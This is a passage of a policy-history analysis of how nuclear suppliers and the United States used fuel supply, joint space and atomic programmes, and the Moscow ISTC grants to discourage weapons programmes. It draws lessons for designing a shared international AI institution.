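In June 1974, weeks after India's nuclear test, the United States announced plans to supply reactors to Egypt and Israel, neither of which had ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Japanese opponents of ratification immediately cited the deals as proof that a country could stay out of the treaty and still get fuel. The US administration then required safeguards on every nuclear facility in both countries, and the deals stalled. In November 1975 the main nuclear exporters met in London as the Nuclear Suppliers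 Group and began to coordinate their export rules. Japanese industry became convinced that future supplies depended on ratification, and a government representative told a parliamentary committee that staying out would damage Japan's nuclear power industry. Japan ratified the treaty on 8 June 1976.

The Japanese case is weaker evidence for inducements than the Italian one, because Kissinger and President Ford had also made clear that they now wanted Japan to join the treaty. One Japanese ambassador thought a quiet word from Ford would be the final factor. Fears about nuclear fuel mattered a good deal, but nobody can say whether they would have been enough if American officials had stayed ambiguous about Japan joining.

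### Why losing fuel mattered more than gaining training

Suppose imported nuclear fuel saves a country $100 million a year compared with burning oil (an invented figure). If the country can buy the fuel whether or not it joins the treaty, the saving adds nothing to V. If ministers believe the country has a 40 per cent chance of losing the fuel if it stays out, joining becomes worth $40 million a year to them. The suppliers have spent nothing and still earn money from the sales.

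The Italian, Japanese and South Korean officials whom O'Mahoney quotes talk about uranium, reactors and credit. None of them gives the agency's training or technical projects as a reason to ratify. Training may still have had some effect, since a minister defending an unpopular treaty would naturally mention the biggest benefit. It may also have mattered more to poorer states, whose decisions are less well documented. But Italy and Japan had capable engineers of their own and would have lost little if the agency had cancelled its courses.

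Three circumstances made the threat strong, and an AI bargain might lack any of them. The recipients already depended on foreign supply or had committed to plants that would need it. There were few other sellers, and they were starting to coordinate. The suppliers also had to seem ready to lose a customer, so each exception hurt their credibility. Canada made its demands openly, while the United States mostly hinted, and O'Mahoney suggests that America's many alliance commitments made coercion harder for it. A new AI institution would begin without this leverage because no state would yet rely on it.

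### Gibbons's case for supply, and what Egypt received

Gibbons (2019), in *Supply to Deny*, argues that nuclear supply has done far more to limit the spread of weapons than its critics allow. After India's nuclear test, most major suppliers required recipients to join nonproliferation agreements before receiving assistance, and Gibbons argues from case studies that this persuaded states to join. Gibbons's later book, *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, examines how the United States brought Japan, Indonesia, Egypt and Cuba into the treaty. *Beyond Nonproliferation Hegemony* (Shaw 2022), a review of the book, lists the American methods it covers: routine diplomacy, appeals between leaders, positive inducements such as nuclear assistance, and coercion. These methods worked better on states with close ties to the American-led order. Cuba, which had hardly any such ties, joined the treaty in 2002 after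 an American official accused it of running a biological weapons programme, while Washington was threatening Iraq over similar charges.

Gibbons may underrate coercion, a criticism that one reviewer in Craig, Amadae and colleagues (2024), *Roundtable Review 15-35*, makes especially about the 1995 conference at which members extended the treaty indefinitely. The disagreement is partly about terminology. A reactor sale that depends on ratification is an inducement to a state that has no reactor, as it partly was for South Korea, but the same condition is a threat to a state whose electricity supply already depends on the seller.

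Egypt is the clearest example of an inducement in the ordinary sense. It had signed the treaty in 1968 but held off ratifying it for 13 years. In the late 1970s the United States changed its terms of supply in ways that Egypt would not accept, according to FAS's *Egypt*. Talks with the American company Westinghouse about two power stations broke off in 1979. Egypt's parliament then recommended a nuclear power programme and, Gregory reports, signing "whatever international agreements were necessary" to get the technology. Egypt ratified the treaty in February 1981. The Westinghouse talks had resumed by June, according to Multinational Monitor's *Egypt Moves into Nuclear Arena* (1981), and Egypt and the United States signed a cooperation agreement at the end of that month.

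Egypt's ambassador in London later gave a second motive besides electricity, a 1980 United Nations resolution on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East, which Israel had supported. Egypt had also lost most of its interest in a bomb by the time it joined the treaty. It had reportedly asked the Soviet Union for nuclear arms in 1965 and China in 1967, but NTI's *Egypt* dates the end of its weapons efforts to 1973. So L had already fallen a long way for Egypt's government when the prospect of reactors persuaded it to join.

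Egypt never received the American reactors. Fourteen years after ratification, it had only the two-megawatt research reactor that the Soviet Union had built around 1960, with a larger one on order from Argentina. In April 2026, NTI listed four Egyptian power plants, all under construction. Egyptian officials have blamed the suppliers' export restrictions. Gregory thinks the restrictions had at most a limited effect, and that a shortage of money, weak political support at home and environmental concerns did more to hold the programme back.

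Gregory is probably right about the causes, but the Egyptian complaint still matters for later offers. In its ratification statement (United Nations 1981; IAEA, *Communication Received from Egypt*, 1981), Egypt said that it expected "wholehearted assistance" from industrial nations and described the Article IV right as the codification of "a basic human right". A government that thinks it has received a right will see each new condition as a breach of the agreement, while the supplier sees it as ordinary caution. Egypt's foreign minister complained at the treaty's 1985 review conference about limits that went beyond the agency's safeguards, and Iran made similar complaints in the 1990s. Egypt has since refused to adopt the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. Its worries about its neighbours may be enough to explain the refusal, but disappointment over the reactors probably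 contributed.

Indonesia gave up less by joining, because it had already stopped pursuing a weapon. NTI's *Nonproliferation Tiger* describes how a new president, Suharto, ended the country's military nuclear efforts in 1967, before the treaty existed. Indonesia signed in 1970 and ratified in 1979. The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia's nuclear horizon* (2024) records a second American-supplied reactor in 1979 and a much bigger West German one, on a $50 million contract, in 1987. These deals fit Gibbons's argument that supply encouraged states to join, but Indonesia's first American research reactor dated from 1965, which shows that it could once get such help without the treaty.

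### Whether anyone had agreed to a trade

The idea that the treaty was a grand bargain, in which states accepted restraint in exchange for technology, may be largely a later interpretation. Swango studied the diplomatic record and, according to O'Mahoney's summary, found no shared understanding among the negotiators that states were trading nonproliferation commitments for nuclear help. Swango also found that the United States was unwilling to use fuel supplies as leverage to make states join. Miller (2015) describes Swango's view that the superpowers wanted the treaty mainly to keep West Germany and India from getting the bomb.

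O'Mahoney's account of the events of 1974 to 1976 is mostly compatible with Swango's, though O'Mahoney presents it as a challenge. Swango describes what negotiators understood in the 1960s, and Nixon's order against arm-twisting is consistent with that description. Several years later, suppliers frightened by India's nuclear test turned Article IV into something like a trade. They made nuclear assistance conditional by changing their export policies, without any change to the treaty's text.

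A more awkward objection is statistical. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009), which O'Mahoney also reports, found that on average, membership made no difference to whether a state received civilian nuclear technology, or even made it less likely to sign a cooperation agreement with a supplier. If states had to join the treaty to get nuclear help, members should have received more of it.

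O'Mahoney replies that successful threats do not appear in such data. Italy, Japan and South Korea all gave in to threats, so no supplier had to cut them off. A hypothetical set of 110 states shows how this could mislead a researcher.

| Group (invented) | States | In the treaty? | Receive nuclear help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Little nuclear industry, joined early | 80 | Yes | 0 |
| Depend on imported fuel, joined under threat | 20 | Yes | 20 |
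| Stayed out, supplied for strategic reasons | 5 | No | 5 |
| Stayed out, not supplied | 5 | No | 0 |

In this example, 20 per cent of members receive help, compared with 50 per cent of outsiders. Membership seems to reduce a state's chances of receiving help, even though 20 members would have lost their supply by staying out. Researchers can remove part of this distortion by adjusting for the size of each country's nuclear industry. Adjusting for a private warning that worked is much harder, because the dataset records only the agreement that followed and not the telegram containing the warning.

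This is a good reply, but O'Mahoney offers it tentatively, and three cases give it only limited support. All three are holdouts that eventually ratified. Canada also had a reactor deal under way with Argentina when India tested its device, but Argentina stayed out of the treaty until 1995. A full count would have to include the governments that resisted such pressure or found another seller. The archives show that tying supply to membership worked on some important states, but not how often it worked.

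### Whether the help spreads the weapon

Nuclear assistance also teaches people skills that are useful for making bombs. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) analysed more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to build a bomb, especially when they faced security threats. The result held even for help that suppliers thought innocuous, such as training scientists or providing research reactors. Brief case studies of India and Pakistan support this finding, and Fuhrmann concludes that no assistance is "proliferation-proof".

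Brown and Kaplow found a similar pattern when they examined whether countries that received technical cooperation from the IAEA since 1972 went on to pursue nuclear weapons. Help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the chain of steps from mining uranium to dealing with spent fuel, was a statistically and substantively significant factor in decisions to seek the bomb. Two of those steps, enriching uranium and extracting plutonium, can also produce the explosive material. This is a concern for designers of a shared AI institution because the help came from a multilateral agency that runs its own inspections. The finding gives no reason to worry about projects in areas such as cancer treatment. For AI, the nearest equivalent of fuel-cycle help would be instruction in training frontier models, which is also what an ambitious recipient would most want.

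Neither study could assign assistance at random. A government that is thinking about weapons has a reason to ask for civilian help, so interest in weapons may lead to assistance rather than result from it. Researchers can control for rivalries and wealth but can't observe what a leader privately intends. Weapons programmes are also rare, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today, so a handful of cases can strongly affect the results.

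Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, points out that other researchers have used similar methods and reached different answers. Matthew Kroenig blames only sensitive assistance, such as exports of plutonium-extraction technology. Philipp Bleek's models support neither Kroenig nor Fuhrmann, and in some of them states that received civilian help were less likely to acquire weapons. Bleek found this so implausible that he attributed it to a missing variable. Alexander Montgomery got a similar result and took it more seriously. The statistics therefore justify some caution about what a supplier teaches, but they don't establish how much danger an ordinary training programme adds.

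Gibbons replies that these studies are incomplete, because assistance also brings states into agreements that make a later weapons programme more costly. Both effects can occur together. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of 20 states has a 5 per cent chance of starting a weapons programme, for an expected total of one programme. If assistance raises each state's chance to 8 per cent, the expected total rises to 1.6. If states must join the treaty to get assistance, and inspections then halve the risk, the total falls to 0.8. An estimate that compares states with the same treaty status would capture the rise but not the fall. The fall can be credited to assistance only if the states would not have joined without it.

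### How help weakened Yugoslavia's programme

Hymans goes further than Gibbons, arguing that assistance can damage a weapons programme from inside. A bomb takes years of committed work by good scientists. Training abroad gives those scientists contacts who may offer them jobs and an international reputation that secret weapons work would ruin. Some leave, and others stay but criticise the programme more freely because they could leave if they had to.

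Yugoslavia was a demanding test of this idea because it received a great deal of nuclear help at a time when suppliers asked for little in return. The Soviet Union agreed in 1956 to build it a 6.5-megawatt research reactor and supplied the fuel without conditions. In 1960 the United States offered a smaller reactor and $150,000 of equipment for extracting plutonium on an experimental scale. Norwegian engineers began training Yugoslav staff to extract plutonium in 1962, and the staff produced their first small quantities in 1966. In 1974, soon after Yugoslavia joined the NPT, President Josip Broz Tito ordered a weapons project, which lasted until 1987 without producing a weapon.

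By the time Tito gave the order, Yugoslavia had been losing many of its best scientists for two decades. It sent 440 scientists abroad for specialised training in the 1950s. Most returned, but many of the most talented stayed in the West, and the country had so few physicists of international standard that losing even a few was serious. One physicist who left in 1955 wanted to return until he noticed that those who did were not getting the leading jobs. Yugoslavia withdrew from CERN in 1961 mainly over money, but it also mentioned the Yugoslavs who did not want to come back.

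Hymans doesn't claim that Yugoslavia would otherwise have built a bomb, and attributes the failure mainly to bad management. The theory applies best to smaller developing countries with badly run programmes. Hymans expects large countries such as India and China to absorb the losses from emigration, so the theory doesn't cover India, one of Fuhrmann's two case studies. The opposite danger is that people bring secrets home, as Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, did after working for a Dutch employer in the 1970s. Those secrets helped Pakistan build its bomb. When trained scientists emigrate, their training is less dangerous to the state that provided it, but also less valuable to the recipient.

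### Which states joined

States that join a treaty differ from states that refuse, and many members would have behaved the same way without it. Because of this selection problem, the number of states that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty is weak evidence of what the assistance achieved. Many of them had neither the means nor any reason to build a bomb in 1968. A government that never wanted nuclear weapons gives up as little by renouncing them as WAICO's members did by signing, so its signature doesn't show that training persuaded it to join.

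The governments that cared most about being able to build nuclear weapons stayed out of the treaty. India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, thought she had to keep that option open because of China and Pakistan, according to documents in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*. In 1974 the United States offered Israel a power reactor. Israel backed away when the United States extended the safeguards to every nuclear facility in the country, perhaps because inspectors would then have entered the Dimona site, where Israel was making material for weapons. If so, Israel valued keeping Dimona closed to inspectors more than it valued a power reactor.

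Selection doesn't explain every signature, since South Korea and Yugoslavia kept trying to get nuclear weapons after signing. Italy and Japan had no weapons programmes in 1974, but each had an influential group that wanted to keep the option open, and India's test made that group more vocal. Ikle argued for pressing both countries to ratify because ratification would make it harder to win domestic support for a decision to build weapons.

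These two come closest to the kind of state whose decision an inducement could change. They were undecided, they needed something that only a few suppliers could sell, and accepting the limit would mean giving up an option they might one day have used. Japan's ratification was still in doubt in early 1975, when Masahiro Nishibori, the country's disarmament ambassador, told an American official that if Japan did not ratify then, it never would.

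## American support for joint European atomic and rocket programmes

Italy and Japan could treat the Non-Proliferation Treaty largely as a question of fuel supply, but a government that wants nuclear weapons for prestige is harder to win over with uranium. In the 1950s and 1960s the United States tried an inducement closer to what such a government wants. It encouraged its European allies to put their scientists and money into shared civilian programmes that, like weapons programmes, were large, difficult and glamorous. The historian John Krige examines this policy in *Sharing Knowledge, Shaping Europe* (Krige 2016) and calls it "positive disarmament", a phrase from Vice-President Hubert Humphrey.

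### Prestige as a reason to want the bomb

The political scientist Scott Sagan distinguished three models of why states build nuclear weapons or decide not to. In the security model, they want protection from foreign threats, above all nuclear ones. In the domestic politics model, the bomb serves particular groups at home, such as an ambitious laboratory or a branch of the armed forces. In the norms model, the bomb is a symbol of a modern, important state, though under different norms a state can gain the same prestige by renouncing it.

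France is the usual example of the norms model. *Reassessing Why States Build or Forgo Nuclear Weapons* (2021) argues that this is too simple, because security also mattered to French leaders. *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* finds that security concerns lie behind the other two models as well. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Nuclear Weapons and Clear Lines* gives prestige much more weight. It says leaders' military reasons are often weak and concocted, and that Britain and France kept most of their arsenals after the Cold War partly for status. Outsiders will have trouble settling this disagreement, because a government that wants a bomb for prestige will usually give a military reason.

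If a state wants the bomb partly for prestige, a shared programme can make up for forgoing it only if the programme confers comparable standing and the state can claim the achievement as its own. The second requirement is hard for a joint programme to meet, since a country that builds a quarter of a rocket gets perhaps a quarter of the credit. Any standing gained from the programme adds to V in the participation condition. Even a programme that meets both requirements does not address the fear of a government that wants the bomb as protection against its neighbours.

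### How the substitution was meant to work

Humphrey used the phrase in March 1966 at a meeting of the National Aeronautics and Space Council, which coordinated American space policy. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, wanted to look at each country's technical capacity and push it to use that capacity to the limit in space. Humphrey asked whether this was "positive disarmament". McNamara said it was, because many countries felt they had to make technological progress through military hardware. (The account is second-hand. Goodby (1966), in *Memorandum for the Record*, wrote it after a colleague's debriefing.)

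The United States supported joint programmes mainly to use up scarce resources that countries could otherwise put into their own weapons. Suppose a country has 1,000 rocket engineers and a missile programme needs 700 of them (invented figures). If a joint satellite launcher employs 400, only 600 are left and the missile is delayed. But joint programmes also train people. If this one trains another 200 engineers, 800 are left for the missile and the country can build both.

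American officials also wanted to influence which rocket technology the Europeans learned. Some liquid fuels can't stay in a rocket's tanks for long, so crews have to load them shortly before launch. This is acceptable for a satellite launcher but a drawback for a missile that must be ready at any moment. In April 1966 the State Department told its embassies that it might offer Europe technology for rockets that use these fuels, hoping to draw money away from solid fuels and storable liquids, which matter much more to the military.

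The United States also wanted its allies to depend on it, since a country that relied on American uranium or expertise would find it harder to act independently. Working together would also let American scientists see how far their allies' programmes had advanced.

### Euratom

The United States first tried this with Euratom. *Sharing Knowledge, Shaping Europe* (Nuti, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2017), a set of reviews of Krige's book with his reply, describes how American diplomats promoted Euratom from 1955. They wanted to bind West Germany to its neighbours and were worried about a German bomb. The State Department hoped to share nuclear knowledge for this purpose, but the Atomic Energy Commission feared it would leak to France through Euratom. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 was also an obstacle because it did not recognise supranational bodies as partners for nuclear contracts.

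Britain preferred to work alone, West Germany disliked tight controls, and France was considering a bomb. All three preferred separate agreements with Washington. Euratom was much weaker at its founding than its sponsors had planned. By then the American offer was also worth less, because the Europeans could get more nuclear knowledge elsewhere.

Euratom also brought its members little prestige, because none could present a jointly controlled programme as a national triumph. Krige adds that the mid-1950s enthusiasm for nuclear power faded as its limits became clear.

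### ELDO and the British fear of a trap

The European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) grew out of Blue Streak, a British nuclear missile. Britain cancelled the missile in April 1960, after spending some £60 million on it, because it was expensive and too vulnerable to attack. Ministers considered turning it into a satellite launcher. Krige (1993), in *The Launch of ELDO*, found that officials cited prestige both for and against the idea. They argued that giving up the rocket would damage Britain's prestige, but also that a programme that "obviously strained our resources" could be "positively harmful" to its reputation. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan worried that cancellation would make the country look too dependent on the United States. The government looked for European partners to share the cost and also wanted closer relations with France.

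France agreed in principle but wanted to build the second stage itself, using a type of rocket already in its military plans. It also asked for British knowledge of guidance and of re-entry technology, which lets a warhead survive its return through the atmosphere. Krige sees more in this than an attempt to get missile secrets, since the money would come from the French defence budget and the minister needed something to show for it. France dropped the demand in January 1961, mainly because President Charles de Gaulle intervened. Still, France had been interested in the programme partly because it might help with missiles, whereas Washington later hoped ELDO would do the opposite.

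By 1966 Britain was paying nearly 39 per cent of ELDO's budget for a rocket it considered poor value, and it threatened to leave. This alarmed American officials. Dutch sources had told them that the French military would welcome ELDO's breakup, because France could then spend its contribution on national, mostly military programmes. This is hearsay, but it is the best sign that the joint programme was using money that France would otherwise have spent on weapons. In July the White House made support for ELDO official policy in Rostow (1966), *National Security Action Memorandum No. 354*.

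The United States helped on condition that members did not use the technology for missiles or pass it to outsiders, and that they respected their commitments to Intelsat, the international satellite communications system in which the United States had the largest share. The Intelsat condition was unrelated to weapons. A European report accused Washington of trying to secure a monopoly in communications satellites. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in France* responded by listing past American help, including export licences for a storable liquid fuel, one of the types that American officials had said they wanted Europe to avoid.

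According to Krige's book, the British saw American technological help as a "trap" that would let Washington control their "freedom of action". They had some reason to, since Blue Streak contained American engine and airframe designs and Britain needed American clearance before it could offer the rocket to France and Germany. Later in the 1960s, Britain wanted to develop centrifuges for enriching uranium with the Germans and the Dutch, but an earlier agreement forbade it to use what it had learned from the Americans. American inspectors let the project go ahead despite glaring evidence of a breach, apparently because they thought the British machines were too "primitive" to be a commercial threat.

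In April 1966, the prospect of American cooperation helped to delay Britain's departure from ELDO. But according to Krige, Britain stayed because it discovered that the fines for leaving would cost more than staying.

### Which countries built the bomb

France tested its first bomb in February 1960, two years after Euratom began work and before ELDO existed. Neither programme offered anything like the standing of an independent nuclear force, which France also wanted for security reasons. American caution weakened the offer further. France was the ally that most wanted a national achievement, but Washington trusted it least with the technology. In April 1966 a senior Pentagon official asked colleagues to take particular care not to export booster technology to the French.

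West Germany belonged to both organisations, paid 22 per cent of ELDO's budget and never built a bomb. One of Krige's reviewers, Or Rabinowitz, thinks a range of American efforts contributed to that decision. But the country relied on the United States for its defence, and Gene Gerzhoy, whom Rabinowitz and a second reviewer cite, attributes its restraint to American coercion. The Kennedy administration had also tried to satisfy German ambitions with a plan for a nuclear force shared among allies. Because the military guarantee, American pressure and the two civilian programmes all discouraged a German bomb, it is impossible to tell how much the programmes contributed.

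The same problem arises with Italy, which paid about a tenth of ELDO's budget and was also under American protection. Despite years of joint programmes, Italian officials were still resisting the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1974, and Italy ratified it only after suppliers threatened its uranium supply.

American officials had similar ideas for Japan and India after China's first nuclear test in 1964. Japan did not build nuclear weapons, though it too had an American security guarantee. India accepted American help with space while developing a nuclear programme, so it is the clearest counterexample to the claim that a country of limited means can't afford both.

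### Krige and the reviewers

Krige admits that positive disarmament was "imaginative, if hubristic" and achieved far less than its supporters hoped. Krige places most of the blame on Washington, where fear of leaks prevented the State Department from working closely with the Atomic Energy Commission and the space agency NASA, as the policy required. Krige still thinks technology gave the United States useful influence, and that sharing some things while withholding others works better than refusing everything. Britain, for example, built a bomb by itself after the United States cut it out of nuclear collaboration in the 1940s.

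Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, thinks the same cases show how little such influence could do. The Europeans knew what the Americans intended and adapted the programmes to their own purposes. Where they already had the technology, as with centrifuges, Washington had to give way. Krige's explanation implies that a better organised offer might have worked, whereas Wellerstein's implies that the recipients would have found a way round that too. The French bomb supports Wellerstein, since it is hard to imagine a civilian project persuading de Gaulle to give it up. For West Germany and Italy, the evidence is not decisive either way.

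Jayita Sarkar, the other reviewer, doubts that the method would work on an adversary. All the main cases in the book are rich countries already allied to the United States, and the method depends on access to their scientists and officials. Krige replies that collaboration with adversaries is possible and suggests trying positive disarmament on North Korea. Krige's example is Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, whose contacts in North Korea produced much of what outsiders know about its centrifuges. This is a good argument for scientific contact as a source of information, but it doesn't answer Sarkar's doubt about diverting a hostile state from building weapons, because North Korea kept its own.

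### How the post-Apollo offer shrank

The American proposal to share the space programme that would follow the Apollo moon landings shows Krige's point about leaks most clearly. Thomas Paine, the head of NASA, presented it to European governments in October 1969. Sebesta (1995), in *United States - European Space Cooperation in the Post-Apollo Programme*, notes that the United States had until then avoided joint development of any technology with commercial or military value. In November, Paine told President Nixon that one aim was to help the Europeans avoid wasting resources on "obsolescent developments". The French worried that the offer would crowd out their plans for an independent European launcher. Little of the offer remained by June 1972.

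| Part of the programme | Purpose | Estimated development cost | Offer to Europe by 1971 | White House decision, June 1972 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shuttle | Reusable craft for reaching low orbit | $5.15 billion | Build some parts, worth about $100 million by 1972 | Discourage |
| Space tug | Carry satellites from the Shuttle to higher orbits | $1 billion | Develop it | Refuse |
| Research module, later Spacelab | Laboratory in the Shuttle's cargo bay | $250 million | Develop one or more | Welcome |

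Krige (2011), in *NASA - W. European Collaboration in the Post-Apollo Program*, emphasises the fear that a larger role would leak important technology to Europe. Some of the people involved thought the fear exaggerated, but the White House still cut the offer. Behr, in *Memorandum From Robert M. Behr of the National Security Council Staff* (1971), called the views of the president's science adviser on technology transfer "largely intuitive". NASA's *Items of Interest* (1971) records that Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, understood that the transfer would be small and controllable. The following March, NASA's deputy head, George Low, wrote privately that too much transfer was "probably not a valid concern".

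Besides worrying about leaks, NASA preferred to build everything at home because foreign partners would make a difficult project harder to manage. Others wanted to protect American jobs, or feared that Europe might hold up the Shuttle once it controlled some of the parts. The Europeans most hoped to learn how NASA ran such huge projects, which they could do only by working inside one. Having Europe build a separate laboratory avoided nearly all these problems. According to ESA's *Spacelab beginnings*, the laboratory had to be separable from the Shuttle, paid for by Europe and free of any need to transfer highly advanced technical information. An offering state could make the same choice with AI by giving members a separate laboratory and keeping them away from its frontier models.

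Cutting the offer also damaged trust. European governments had spent or committed $11.5 million on preliminary studies, and The Space Review reports that two industrial groups had been studying the tug since 1970. In April 1972 Secretary of State William Rogers warned that limiting Europe to the module would look like a clear reversal and that the United States would lose its reputation for integrity (*Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon*). In July a British minister told Parliament that Washington had explained the cut by citing changes to the programme and uncertainty about whether it needed a tug (Hansard, 1972).

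That October, *Information Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for European Affairs (Stoessel)* reported that the larger European countries had reacted differently. West Germany was still keen, because it would learn more from even a modest part in the most advanced project than from building an inferior European rocket. Britain lost interest as its prospective work became smaller and less sophisticated. France wanted to launch whatever satellites it liked without American permission, and perhaps also to improve its missiles. In 1973 the Europeans agreed to build Spacelab, but they also approved Ariane, a launcher of their own.

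## The Moscow centre that paid weapons scientists for civilian research

The United States offered its joint atomic and rocket programmes to allied governments. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, it joined Russia, Japan and the European Community in founding the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow, under an agreement of November 1992. The centre gave grants for civilian research directly to a former enemy's weapons scientists. Many of them valued it highly, but Russia later left.

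State funding for Russian science fell by 75 per cent between 1991 and 1994. In 1996 Vladimir Nechai, the director of Russia's second-largest nuclear research centre, killed himself. According to PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region, his staff had gone more than five months without pay and were "close to starvation". Western governments feared that such scientists would sell their skills to Iran, Iraq or North Korea. Officials at the Moscow centre estimated that 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists had worked in the Soviet Union when it collapsed.

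### How a grant worked

ISTC's *Statute* (1994) allowed any person or institution to propose a project, but weapons scientists normally applied through their research institutes. Their own government then had to approve the proposal and certify that the senior people on the team had weapons expertise. The centre's board could not fund a project without that approval, so the Russian government decided which of its scientists foreigners could pay. Scientists at four biological weapons institutes under Russia's Defence Ministry were among those the United States most wanted to reach, but the institutes never submitted a project, according to *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by GAO, the audit office of the United States Congress.

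Each funding government reviewed the proposals separately, and the funders' representatives on the board then made the final choice together. Three American departments (State, Defense and Energy) read about 1,000 proposals a year, including those for a sister centre in Ukraine. They checked whether the institute had dealings with Iran, whether the science was sound and whether the results could help a weapons programme. They rejected a proposal for a rocket that would launch several satellites at once, because the same technology could launch several warheads. They also wanted senior weapons scientists to make up at least half of each team, though they had to take the host government's word for who qualified. Before a board meeting in March 2001, they reviewed 148 proposals, found that 92 met their criteria and funded 31.

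The centre paid the scientists through their personal bank accounts, tax free. Senior scientists got $20 to $22 a day when the average Russian worker earned about $4, so fifty days on a grant paid about a year's average wage. Their institute received equipment for the project and no more than 10 per cent for overheads. This kept most of the money from directors and ministries.

Centre staff, most of them Russian, visited each project at least once. They interviewed scientists in private and compared timesheets with the accounts. American defence auditors also checked a sample, carrying out 84 audits in 1999 and 2000, and mostly found sloppy timekeeping. The worst violation that staff at the Ukrainian centre could recall was a scientist charging for days spent in hospital.

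The inspectors, however, could see very little beyond the project itself. They had to give 20 to 35 days' notice, and the institute could keep them away from unrelated rooms and records. The agreements did not stop scientists from doing weapons research for the institute on days they weren't working on the project. GAO found that three-quarters of the senior scientists on American-funded projects in 2000 spent 100 days or fewer on them, and nearly half spent 50 or fewer. If each of the 6,500 scientists worked about the middle of the range GAO recorded, their work amounted to only about 2,000 full-time posts.

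By 2012 the centre had spent more than $860 million on about 2,760 projects with 74,000 participants at more than 900 institutions, according to the National Research Council's *The Unique U.S.-Russian Relationship in Biological Science and Biotechnology* (2013). That averages less than $50 million a year, or about $12,000 per participant over the whole period, including equipment and travel. Russian institute leaders credited the centre with helping them survive the 1990s, and valued the international recognition and the chance to do world-class research.

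### What the scientists said they would do

Deborah Yarsike Ball, who worked at the American weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber surveyed more than 600 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 Russian institutes. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) examined whether Western money made scientists less likely to work for hostile governments. Half the scientists surveyed had received Western grants, 12 per cent had applied without success and 38 per cent had never applied, according to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a 2004 lecture by Ball.

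About 21 per cent of the scientists said they would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their field. Among those with Western grants the share was 12 per cent, and among the rest it was 25 per cent. (Two equal groups with those shares would average 18.5 per cent, so the calculations probably cover slightly different sets of answers.) Scientists with Western grants were also less willing to go than those with only Russian grants. Ball concluded that "the programs work".

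The survey missed the people who mattered most for nuclear weapons, because Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy refused to let the researchers into its institutes. Ball and Gerber asked scientists elsewhere about weapons experience, and those with it were neither more nor less willing to go. This makes the gap in the sample slightly less worrying, but people who had spent their careers in closed nuclear cities may have differed from other weapons researchers.

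It is also hard to tell how much of the difference the grants caused. American reviewers favoured senior scientists, and Ball found that older scientists were less willing to leave. Researchers can adjust for age more easily than for ambition or friends in the West. The fairest comparison would be between grant recipients and scientists who applied and failed, since both groups wanted Western money. Only about 70 scientists in the sample had applied and failed, and the 25 per cent figure combines them with the much larger group that never applied.

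Even a perfectly matched comparison would have measured only intentions. Telling an interviewer that one would consider a job in Tehran commits a scientist to nothing, and the question covered civilian as well as military work. Moving there requires an offer, a way past the Russian security services and a willingness to uproot a family. Dishonest answers could also have distorted the results, because the State Department paid for the survey to evaluate its own programme, and a scientist living on a Western grant had an obvious reason to give the answer the funder hoped for.

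If the grants caused the whole gap of 13 percentage points, 1,300 fewer of 10,000 recipients would consider going. Nobody knows what share of the willing ever went, but if it was, say, one in a thousand, the grants would have kept one or two people at home. Even that might justify the cost, given what Abdul Qadeer Khan did for Pakistan's bomb. A post on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2010) points out that the centre knew how many scientists it had helped but not how many it had missed, and that Russian engineers had earlier helped Iran's missile programme.

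### The donors' doubts

The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Quits $1Bln Aid for Weapons Program* (2011) quotes Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official, who thought the centre had probably undone whatever good it did "by supporting these institutes, which are weapons institutes". In 2001, American reviewers were already considering whether a grant might keep open a weapons laboratory that would otherwise have cut back its research.

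The centre's rules against funding weapons work could not remove this danger. An institute might be about to lose 150 scientists because it cannot pay them. If they all stay because they receive grants for vaccine research, each might spend 100 days a year on vaccines and the other 120 working days on weapons. The donors have paid only for vaccines, but the institute gets 18,000 days of weapons research a year that it would otherwise have lost. Whether this is worse than letting the scientists go depends on whether they would have taken their skills to Pyongyang or done something harmless, such as opening a shop in Moscow.

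The best evidence for Sokolski's charge comes from a separate US Energy Department programme, which also paid former Soviet weapons scientists and sent some of its money through the Moscow centre. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined payments to 6,453 people on 97 of the programme's projects. More than half had never claimed any weapons experience, and 15 per cent were born in 1970 or later, too late to have contributed much to Soviet weapons. Officials at 10 of the 22 Russian and Ukrainian institutes that GAO contacted said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. In 2008 Congress discovered that some institutes receiving American aid were working on Iran's nuclear power station at Bushehr.

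These findings are a stronger criticism of the programme's later years than of its early ones. In 1994 a laboratory that kept its staff was at least keeping them from selling their skills elsewhere. By 2007 officials at the laboratories saw little danger that scientists would leave for hostile countries, so the grants mainly helped the institutes compete with Western employers. Kevin Ryan, a retired American general at Harvard, replied that Russia's military institutes threatened the United States far less than Iran's or North Korea's weapons programmes did. That argument for tolerating the grants' help to Russia's military institutes was easier to make in 2011 than it would be now.

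### Why Russia left

President Dmitry Medvedev ordered Russia's withdrawal on 11 August 2010. The funding governments wanted Russia to stay until at least the end of 2014 so that existing projects could finish, according to ISTC's *Statement of the 52nd Governing Board* (2010). Russia agreed in 2011 to let approved projects finish. The Moscow office closed in July 2015 and the secretariat moved to Astana, Kazakhstan, as ISTC's *Withdrawal of the Russian Federation from the Agreement* records.

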